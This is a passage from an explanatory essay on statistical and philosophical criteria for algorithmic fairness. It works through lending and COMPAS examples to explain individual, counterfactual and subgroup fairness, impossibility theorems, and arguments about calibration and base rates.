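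Somebody has to supply the distance, and Dwork and colleagues regard justifying it as one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it, and they expect it to be public and open to revision. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions another proposal that uses a human arbiter.

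How the distance is calculated can matter a great deal. A hiring example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) divides the difference between two applicants' job experience by the largest difference in the data set. Two applicants five years apart then have a distance of 0.5 on experience if the largest difference is ten years, but only 0.125 if a single very experienced applicant raises it to forty.

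The distance can also settle the dispute over selection rates. Suppose it is 0 if two applicants would both repay or both default, and 1 if only one would repay. If we pair each member of A with a member of B as closely as possible, 200 of the 1,000 pairs will contain a repayer and a defaulter, so the average distance is 0.2. Dwork and colleagues prove that this average is the largest gap in selection rates that individual fairness allows, here 20 percentage points.

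Suppose somebody thinks that B's lower repayment rate reflects unequal opportunities. They might set the distance between the strongest applicant in A and the strongest in B to 0, then do the same for the second strongest in each group, and so on. The average distance is then 0, and the bank has to approve both groups at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues note that this kind of adjustment fits one philosophy behind affirmative action. People who disagree about equal selection rates will therefore probably also disagree about how to set the distance.

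### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each applicant with a hypothetical version of the same person who belongs to another group. Let D(A) and D(B) be the decisions that the person would get as a member of A and of B, and let x be the person's actual features, X. For a member of A, *counterfactual fairness* requires:

> P(D(A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D(B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

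To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst needs a causal model, a set of equations for how the group and unobserved background factors produce the features. The analyst estimates the background factors from the applicant's actual features, switches the applicant's group, and recalculates every feature the group influences. The system then makes a decision using the recalculated features.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the criterion as holding all other attributes constant, but Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the trait does not affect. If an applicant took a career break because she is a woman, their version removes the break when it changes her sex. Holding all other attributes constant would keep the break, as if only the sex field on her application form had been edited.

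In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that leaves race out and sets prices by colour alone therefore unfairly overcharges members of that race. If it adds race to a linear model, the model can separate the two reasons for buying a red car, and its predictions become counterfactually fair.

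Counterfactual fairness can also rule out accurate predictions. If prejudiced employers turn away members of B, who then can't repay their loans, belonging to B is a cause of default. A bank that predicted every default correctly would have equal error rates but would not be counterfactually fair.

People can disagree about the causal model. For a study of law students, Kusner and colleagues assumed that each student's "knowledge" affects grades and test marks and is independent of race and sex. Someone who believes that unequal schools affect what students know would draw a different model and could reach a different conclusion about fairness. Statistics Netherlands' *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* describes a practical method of this type, which bases its causal relations on both data and domain knowledge.

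More data may not resolve such disagreements. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experiments on every variable. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone has to choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to separating sex from the rest of a person also applies here. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of sex or race as shorthand for several more specific changes, such as changing how an employer perceives an applicant's race.

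Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that auditors can nearly do without the causal model, because counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates and any system with equal selection rates needs only a trivial modification to become counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any system with equal selection rates that ignores causal assumptions, one can construct a causal model that fits the data and under which the system is unfair.

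A simple example supports Silva. Suppose half of each group was born on an odd date, and the bank approves only members of A born on odd dates and members of B born on even dates. It approves 50% of each group, yet every applicant would have got the opposite decision as a member of the other group, so equal selection rates don't prove that a system is counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt's first claim does hold if group membership is statistically independent of the model's background factors. In that case, unequal selection rates prove that a system is not counterfactually fair.

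### Many overlapping groups

A bank can meet a fairness criterion for race and for sex separately and still discriminate against people with a particular combination of the two. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population divided equally by race and by sex, and a system that approves only Black men and white women. It approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people, but no Black women. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*. It also happens by accident. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making models fair often satisfy a criterion for each trait separately but violate it substantially for combinations of traits.

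The remedy is to require fairness for a whole family of subgroups. For selection rates, Kearns and colleagues require that every subgroup g in the family satisfy:

> (share of applicants in g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

The tolerance γ limits the product of a group's share of applicants and its gap from the average approval rate, so small groups get less protection. With γ = 0.005, a system can approve a group that makes up 2% of applicants at a rate 20 percentage points below the average, because 0.02 × 0.20 is only 0.004. For a group that makes up half of applicants, even a gap of 1.2 points is too large, because 0.5 × 0.012 is 0.006. Kearns and colleagues allow this because there is too little data on small groups to estimate their rates precisely, but that reason may not satisfy members of those groups.

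Somebody has to choose the tolerance, the protected traits and the family of subgroups. The family cannot include every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect system is unfair to the group of people it wrongly refuses. Simple combinations of traits are a natural choice, but ten yes-or-no traits already produce 1,024 combinations.

Calibration within groups has a similar loophole. The bank could give every member of A a score of 0.6 and every member of B a score of 0.4. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 the bank would approve everyone in A and refuse everyone in B, including the 400 who would repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) propose *multicalibration* to close this loophole in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every large enough subgroup from a chosen family.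 If the family includes members of B with five years in the same job, their scores must also approximately match the rate at which they repay.

The subgroups need not involve protected traits, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make any model multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. A richer family of subgroups protects more people but generally takes more data and computation. The protection also depends on what the data include. If the bank knew only each applicant's group, it could do no better than scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Multicalibration doesn't correct biased labels either.

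### Which formulas an auditor can check

The ratings below assume that the bank has already fixed its target, groups and tolerance, and that it records each applicant's group.

| Criterion | Unambiguous? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Yes | Yes, as soon as the bank has made its decisions |
| Predictive parity | Yes, at a stated threshold | Yes, from the loans the bank made |
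| Calibration within groups | Yes, with stated score bands | Above the threshold, yes; below it, only with test loans |
| Equal error rates | Yes, at a stated threshold | Only with test loans |
| Equal share of wrongly flagged people | Only with a stated denominator | Only with test loans |
| Individual fairness | Only with an agreed distance | An auditor can find breaches but can't rule them out |
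| Counterfactual fairness | Only with an agreed causal model | Only by accepting assumptions that nobody can test |
| Fairness over many subgroups, including multicalibration | Only with a stated family of subgroups | An auditor can find breaches but may struggle to rule them out |

Predictive parity is much easier for a bank to check than equal error rates, because it doesn't involve refused applicants. This gives lenders a practical reason to prefer it, regardless of which criterion is fairer.

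To check individual fairness, the auditor needs access to the system itself, because the bank's records contain only decisions, not probabilities of approval. The 2,000 applicants form 1,999,000 pairs, which a computer can compare easily. But *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that checking a sample cannot guarantee that the condition holds for every pair in the population.

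Auditing many subgroups is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is essentially as hard as finding a rule that predicts the bank's decisions from protected traits. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can do this quickly for every data set, although ordinary learning algorithms often succeed in practice. Finding such a subgroup proves a breach, but one may exist even if the search finds none.

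Estimates for small subgroups are statistically noisy. If a subgroup contains 30 people who would repay, an estimated true positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) finds that audits comparing single numbers with a fixed limit often report noise as violations in small groups and miss real disparities in larger ones. Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to the size of the group and identify the smallest disparity detectable in the data.

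Adding more criteria to the list can't certify that a system is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' features have different distributions, a system can satisfy any finite list of criteria of a broad type and still violate another criterion of that type. However, the theorem counts any difference between the groups' average values as a violation, whether or not anyone would object to it. For example, if the bank recorded typing speed and A's applicants typed slightly faster on average than B's, that difference would count as a violation.

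## Which fairness criteria can hold together

The lending system had equal error rates at a threshold of 0.5 and predictive parity at 0.9, but it didn't have both at either threshold. Chouldechova proved that if the groups have different base rates, it is almost always impossible to satisfy both, even with a better model. The proof was a response to a public dispute about a tool used in American courts.

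### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016, the American newsroom ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants and explained how it analyzed the scores in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to criminal records and counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years. They treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

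| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, lower risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, lower risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Reoffenders among those rated higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Here a positive prediction is bad for the person, unlike in lending. ProPublica based its accusation on the finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, since defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Other critics of the article noted that the scores were also calibrated. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was taking the point of view of its customers,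 mainly judges, and that the tool looks very different to defendants, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals".

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had included too many reoffenders in its two-year data set. They made up 45.1% of the data, but only 36.2% after a correction. The correction changes the predictive values but hardly affects the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding, which concerns error rates, therefore still holds.

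### Chouldechova's identity

Let p be a group's base rate, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of selected people for whom the target is true. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In a group of N people, the target is true for pN, and the system selects TPR × pN of them. For every correct selection there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people for whom the target is false gives the false positive rate:

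> FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate, only the first factor can differ between them. That factor is the odds that the target is true, so it differs whenever the groups' base rates do.

In the lending example, the odds of repayment are 1.5 in A and 0.667 in B. If the bank keeps the true positive rate at 80% in both groups and requires that 80% of approved applicants repay, the false positive rate has to be 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30% in A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 13.3% in B.

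The same calculation explains much of the gap in the COMPAS data. If the tool had identified white reoffenders as often as Black ones, and its predictive value had been 63.0% for both groups, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27.5%, still far below the 44.8% for Black defendants.

The criteria can hold together despite different base rates if everyone the bank approves repays, because PPV is then 100% and the second factor is zero. For example, a bank that approved half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters would have equal error rates and predictive parity. But few banks can identify applicants who are certain to repay.

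Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates times the difference between TPR and FPR. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. The bank can close this gap while keeping error rates equal only if it approves defaulters as often as repayers, which makes its decisions no better than random selection.

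Equal selection rates and predictive parity can hold together, however. The bank could approve 250 applicants from each group with a score of 0.9, and 90% of those approved in each group would repay. But it would have to turn away another 250 members of A with the same score.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions:

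1. The scores are calibrated within groups.
2. People for whom the target is true have the same average score in both groups.
3. People for whom the target is false have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the scores predict perfectly.

The lending example shows how the proof works. Let y be the average score of repayers and x that of defaulters, and suppose both are the same in A and B. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of repayers in each group:

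> Group A: 400x + 600y = 600
>
> Group B: 600x + 400y = 400

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be equivalent and have many solutions. The example's actual scores are calibrated but violate the other two conditions, because repayers average 0.76 in A and 0.66 in B, and defaulters average 0.36 in A and 0.22 in B.

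The proof applies to scores from any source, including a loan officer's estimates, so replacing the model with a person would not remove the conflict.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict if they apply to the whole score, except for a useless or perfect score. Requirements on decisions at one threshold are easier to combine:

| Pair of criteria | Can both hold if base rates differ? |
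|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates | Only if the system selects at the same rate whether or not the target is true |
| Equal selection rates and predictive parity | Yes |
| Predictive parity and equal error rates | Only if the target is true for everyone selected, or for nobody selected |
| Calibration and equal average scores for each outcome | Only with perfect prediction |
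| Calibration and equal error rates at one threshold | Sometimes, as in the lending example |

### Measuring the conflict

These theorems show that some criterion must fail, but not by how much. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) calculates the size of the failure for any *globally calibrated* score, meaning one that is calibrated for the population as a whole but not necessarily for each group.

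They measure two kinds of unfairness. *Imbalance* is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. *Miscalibration* is the difference between the groups' outcomes among people with the same score. To add up the differences, they weight each one by the share of the population it concerns, times the two groups' shares of those people. If B is the marked group, meaning that every difference is B minus A, then:

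> weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(G = B | Y = 1) − P(G = B | Y = 0)]

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The term in square brackets is B's share of the people for whom the target is true minus B's share of those for whom it is false.

We turn the bank's decisions into scores to apply the identity. Across the two groups, 800 of the 1,000 approved applicants would repay, so every approved applicant gets a score of 0.8. Of the 1,000 refused applicants, 200 would repay, so every refused applicant gets 0.2. The mean squared error is 0.16. Since B makes up 40% of repayers and 60% of defaulters, the total is 0.16 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.032.

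The error rates are equal, so none of this is imbalance. Half of the population is approved, and 44% of those approved belong to B and 56% to A, so the weight for approved applicants is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.123. B's approved applicants repay 13 percentage points less often than A's, which contributes −0.016. The refused applicants contribute another −0.016.

The four scores behind these lending decisions have a mean squared error of 0.14, so their total is −0.028. All of it is imbalance because the scores are calibrated within groups, whereas the decisions have only miscalibration.

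The same calculation on ProPublica's table, with Black defendants as the marked group, gives a total of 0.026, of which 0.015 is imbalance and 0.012 is miscalibration (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Two thirds of the miscalibration comes from defendants with lower-risk scores. In that group, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. Predictive parity doesn't measure this difference because it covers only defendants with higher-risk scores.

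In experiments on the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin trained four types of new model to predict reoffending, without using race as a feature. They gave the models more and more features and recalibrated each one. As accuracy improved, the total of imbalance and miscalibration shrank almost exactly as the identity predicts, while the split between the two shifted. Since the identity is already proved, this mainly confirms that it still holds when estimated from a limited sample.

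Their second experiment is more informative. They applied standard methods for making models fairer, and methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. The methods also tended to reduce accuracy, which made the total larger. When the researchers penalised imbalance among reoffenders, the imbalance among non-reoffenders reversed direction. They found the same general pattern in three other data sets, on income, credit and bank marketing.

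Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because better accuracy shrinks the total. But the total includes positive and negative terms, which can cancel. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 repayers and 500 defaulters. The bank approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in A, but 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in B. It therefore refuses creditworthy members of B twice as often as those of A. Yet the total is zero, because B makes up half of the repayers and half of the defaulters. The imbalance among repayers cancels the imbalance among defaulters, and the miscalibration among approved applicants cancels that among refused ones. The selection rates are also equal, at 50%. A requirement that limited only the total would allow this system, so requirements should limit each term separately.

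Terms with the same sign can also support opposite complaints, so converting one into the other can change who has the complaint. In the lending example, negative imbalance means that members of B score lower than members of A with the same outcome, so B can complain. Negative miscalibration means that B's approved applicants repay less often than A's, so A can complain that the bank is more lenient towards B.

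### Why a longer list does not certify fairness

The Pokémon theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola concerns lists of criteria that all hold, unlike the conflicting criteria above, and it applies even if the base rates are equal.

Each criterion in the theorem compares the groups' averages of some function of people's features. One such average is the selection rate, where the function equals 1 for people the system selects and 0 for everyone else. The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds if the vector is perpendicular to the criterion's direction. If every criterion on a finite list holds and the vector is not zero, the vector's own direction gives another criterion, which fails. For example, two groups may have the same average income but differ in how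 widely incomes vary. Even if they also pass a check on that variation, they may differ in how many people have extremely high incomes.

The theorem is correct, but its notion of unfairness seems too broad for a decision system. It counts even harmless differences, such as typing speed, as unfair. A bank that approved everybody would still violate some criterion if its records showed any difference between A and B. Groups that repay at different rates will also usually differ in the features that predict repayment, so the theorem counts the information the bank needs as unfairness.

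An auditor can still use a finite list of checks to certify that a system meets a stated criterion. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that if the only criteria of interest are combinations of d features, d checks are enough. For yes-or-no decisions, two checks (on the true and false positive rates) establish equal error rates. The theorem refutes the broader claim that a system treats two groups alike in every respect because it passed a long list of tests.

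The difference that remains can also be small. The researchers calculated which criteria would capture most of the difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, and the best two left a remainder too small to measure. But these criteria came from the data, and people who care about fairness would not necessarily have chosen them.

### Allowing small gaps

The incompatibility theorems assume exact equality, but practical requirements have a tolerance. To see how much this helps, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023, *The Possibility of Fairness*) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that two groups could have while differing by no more than the tolerance on each. Combinations existed only for equal base rates when there was no tolerance, but a tolerance of 5 percentage points allowed many, even when base rates were almost 20 points apart.

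They then looked for fair selections in five real data sets. For various numbers of people to select, they asked whether some set of that size met all three tolerances, with 30% of the selections being wrong. These are some of the results:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected for which a fair set exists |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan, women and men | 20.9% and 24.2% | Any |
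| Long travel time in New York, four racial groups | 48.5% to 69.2% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90.1% and 44.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian language test, women and men | 4.3% and 10.7% | None |

Chouldechova's identity depends on odds, which explains why the language test seems surprising. The test's base rates are only 6.4 points apart, but the odds for men are 2.7 times those for women. For travel time, the highest odds are 2.4 times the lowest, even though the base rates differ by over 20 points. Comparing the odds as well as the base rates therefore helps show whether a set of tolerances is realistic.

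Bell and colleagues searched for these sets using the true outcomes, which a real system doesn't know when it decides, so they showed that a fair selection exists but not that a model could find it. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that models can. Its method adjusts a trained model's output to bring it as close as possible to equal selection rates, equal error rates and predictive parity at once. In experiments, it improved all three with little loss of performance.

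The lending bank could meet a 5-point tolerance on error rates and PPV by approving all 250 members of B who score 0.9 and a random 350 of the 500 members of A who do:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| False positive rate | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |

The bank would then approve 540 repayers instead of 800. It would also refuse 150 members of A by lottery while approving every member of B with the same score.

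The false positive rates are within 5 points of each other mainly because both are low, but A's rate is more than twice B's. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues for comparing ratios because a fixed gap can hide a large relative difference when errors are rare. Ratios can also make a trivial difference look large when both rates are close to zero, so Than sets a floor below which the ratio no longer counts in full. A requirement needs to specify which comparison it uses, because this system would pass a limit of 5 points but fail a ratio limit of 1.25.

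Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If their three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. This is compatible with the results of Bell and colleagues, who use different criteria and tolerances large enough to be useful. The criteria conflict again as the tolerance shrinks towards zero.

### Calibrated scores and equal errors in decisions

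Another way to avoid the conflict is to require that the scores be calibrated and that only the decisions have equal error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) prove that this is possible with the same threshold for both groups exactly when some decision rule has equal error rates and meets two further conditions in each group. The share of selected people for whom the target is true must be at least the threshold, and the share of rejected people for whom the target is false must be more than one minus the threshold.

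The lending system passes unchanged at a threshold of 0.5. At the bank's break-even threshold of 0.80, the same decisions fail because only 72.7% of B's approved applicants repay.

Other decisions would pass. The bank could approve 444 of the 500 members of A who score 0.9, all 250 members of B who score 0.9, and a random 83 of the 190 members of B who score 0.5. The true positive rate would be about 67% in both groups, and the false positive rate about 11%. Of the approved applicants, 90% would repay in A and 80% in B. A new score that gave these 333 members of B a common value of 0.8 would be calibrated and would reach the threshold.

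The new score achieves this by discarding information. The 83 applicants have only a 50% chance of repaying, and a profit-seeking bank would refuse them if it knew this. The method therefore suits cases where one organisation supplies the scores and another makes the decisions, one of the settings Reich and Vijaykumar have in mind. They acknowledge that predictive values remain unequal. Applied to COMPAS, their method removed the gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. In a lending application, it led to higher profits and more loans for creditworthy applicants than leaving out sensitive features did. More informative features make it easier to satisfy both criteria because they separate repayers from defaulters more accurately in each group.

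### Outcomes that are not yes or no

If the bank predicts what share of a loan each applicant will repay, the conflict can disappear. In an example adapted from Elzayn and Goldin, the share repaid is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bank can tell only whether an applicant will repay more than half. It predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for the rest. Group B makes up 90% of the applicants with the higher prediction and 10% of those with the lower one, but among applicants with the same prediction, membership of B is unrelated to the share repaid.

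The predictions are calibrated in both groups, and people who repay the same share get the same prediction regardless of group. But the predictions are imperfect, and the groups' averages are far apart, at 30% for A and 70% for B.

The example depends on group membership being unrelated to repayment within each half, which is unlikely in real data. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns when two conditions both hold. First, B's share of applicants consistently rises or consistently falls as the share repaid increases. Second, average predictions never differ by more than the outcomes themselves. The example violates the second condition because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the share repaid passes one half. A bank can avoid the conflict this way only if it cares about the share repaid. If it cares whether borrowers default, the outcome is again yes or no.

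### People who respond to the rule

The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers people who can choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying their taxes. If a favourable decision is worth r to a person, and complying raises the chance of getting one from the false positive rate (FPR) to the true positive rate (TPR), that person complies when the cost of doing so is at most r × (TPR − FPR).

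An institution that can change r can change the base rates. Penn and Patty prove that it can always equalise the error rates first and then set r for each group so that the same share of each group complies. Equal error rates and equal base rates together ensure predictive parity. However, the same decision may then have different consequences for members of different groups. For example, a bank might have to offer members of B a lower interest rate than members of A.

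Whether different terms are necessary depends on how the costs of complying vary within each group. Penn and Patty give three examples with invented costs:

| | Would comply without any incentive | Would comply under the scheme | Same r for both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's costs are higher throughout | A 50%, B 16% | 50% in both | No |
| B has higher costs on average, but they vary less | A 50%, B 16% | 84% in both | Yes |
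| B has lower costs on average, and they vary less | A 50%, B 84% | 16% in both | Yes, but r is negative |

In the third example, the institution achieves equality by punishing people for complying, until hardly anyone in either group does. This satisfies equal error rates, predictive parity and equal consequences, but defeats the purpose of the rule, so Penn and Patty add a fourth condition that the scheme must not reduce compliance in either group. All four conditions can hold together only if there is some level of cost, zero or higher, at which the same share of each group would comply.

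An institution would have to know a lot about people's costs to design such a scheme. The approach also works only if people can still change the outcome when they learn about the rule. That may be true of tax compliance, but not of a medical diagnosis or a past conviction.

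## Moral reasons for choosing one criterion over another

A bank whose groups of borrowers repay at different rates has to give up some fairness criteria. Neither the impossibility theorems nor the principle of treating like cases alike determines which ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to that principle. ProPublica compared defendants who were alike in what they went on to do, while Northpointe compared defendants who were alike in their scores. The bank needs a moral reason to care more about one kind of likeness than the other.

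### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven criteria on an invented case in which nobody seems to have a complaint. Each person gets a coin at random and is then randomly sent to room A or room B. Each coin is biased and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

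Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems don't force any criterion to fail. Most of them fail anyway:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
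| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are close to fair, while most of those in room A are easy to call. Hedden's argument has three premises:

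1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every fair algorithm satisfies it.
2. The coin algorithm is fair to the people in both rooms.
3. The coin algorithm violates every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.

It follows that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. The argument is valid, and its second premise is hard to deny in the case of coins.

Hedden asks only whether predictions are unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to, and leaves open whether decisions based on those predictions are unfair. A violation of the other criteria may still be evidence that something is wrong. The case doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it doesn't prove that calibration is necessary either. Hedden's reason for favoring calibration is that a miscalibrated score would have a different evidential value for different groups,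 which "seems to amount to treating individuals differently in virtue of their differing group membership".

A drawback of calibration is that it can require a score to depend on group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. The score must then depend on the room to be calibrated in both rooms. Hedden would accept that rather than give up calibration, so a team that follows this argument may have to put a protected trait back into its model.

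### Tracking the base rate

Calibration is not the only criterion that survives the coins. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defends one that was not on Hedden's list, *base rate tracking*:

> average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

Both rooms have an average score of 0.5 and a base rate of 0.5, so the coin algorithm passes. The criterion is based on the idea that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups needs a matching difference between the groups to justify it. It forbids a gap in scores that is larger or smaller than the gap in base rates. The ban on smaller gaps is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bag goes through the scanner although some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people think this is what makes the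 procedure fair.

Base rate tracking is easier to satisfy than calibration. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups. Everyone in the first group, whose base rate is 2/3, gets a score of 5/6, and everyone in the second, whose base rate is 1/3, gets 1/2. The scores are too high by 1/6 in both groups, so they aren't calibrated, but the difference between them still equals the difference in base rates. Choosing this weaker criterion doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems, however. Stewart and colleagues prove that if base rates differ, only a perfect score can satisfy base rate tracking and also give people with the same outcome the same average score in each group. The conflict remains if base rate tracking compares ratios instead of differences.

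According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, the tool's scores deviate significantly from base rate tracking, even though a given score goes with about the same reoffending rate in both groups. The size of the deviation, however, depends on how one converts COMPAS's 1-to-10 scores into probabilities.

Since the criterion uses averages, errors can cancel out. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, discusses an example of Eva's in which old drivers with good credit get the same risk score as young drivers with good credit, although the old ones are safer. For drivers with bad credit, the error favours the old. Eva considers the algorithm fair to old drivers overall. Hu replies that this is little consolation to an old driver with good credit. This seems right if we owe fairness to individuals.

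### What a score means for one person

Hu's main target is the claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people of both sexes, two races and two ages, in equal numbers. Among people with this score, 80% have the predicted outcome in each racial group and in each age group, so the score is calibrated for race and for age. It is not calibrated for sex. Emily, a white woman of 20, has a score of 8, and her chance of the outcome depends on which group we put her in:

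| Emily as one of the… | Share with the outcome among those who score 8 |
|---|---|
| white people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| women | 67.5% |
| white women aged 20 | 70% |

A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and no accepted rule determines which rate is the person's own. Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*. Calibration for race would fix the meaning of Emily's score only if race were the right group for judging her and everyone else. Adding more groups doesn't solve the problem, because no imperfect score is calibrated for every group one could form. If we had a method for finding the right group for each person, we could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

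This is a strong objection to the usual reason for calibration, but a weaker objection to calibration itself. If women with a score of 0.8 repay 90% of the time and men with the same score repay 80% of the time, the bank underrates women as a group, and a calibration requirement would catch this. Hu allows that calibration might have some other justification. But to justify checking calibration by sex and not by age or postcode, the bank needs a reason why sex matters, and it can't get that reason from what scores mean.

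Others doubt that fairness requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, argue that whether miscalibration is unfair depends on how the scores affect people's interests, and describe one case in which it is and one in which it isn't.

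### Groups with a history

The people in rooms A and B have no history of unequal treatment. Nobody has kept those in room B out of good schools, for example, and being in room B doesn't affect how a coin lands. Hedden admits all this but replies that one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

That is correct for a criterion meant to hold in every possible case. But Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, argue that some reasons to care about a model's performance depend on facts about a particular society. In their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. The coin algorithm is wrong twice as often in room B, but it passes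 this test because the people in room B are not disadvantaged and no improvement is possible. A lender that has little data on immigrants but could cheaply obtain records of their rent payments would probably fail.

According to David Gray Grant, also discussed in the encyclopedia, people from poor neighbourhoods tend to have fewer of the features that predict repayment, so those who would repay find it hard to show that they differ from their neighbours. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". It gives creditworthy applicants in a disadvantaged group a reason to complain about a low true positive rate, even if the score is calibrated. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a direct reply to Hedden. According to the reply, morally different types of prediction call for different fairness criteria.

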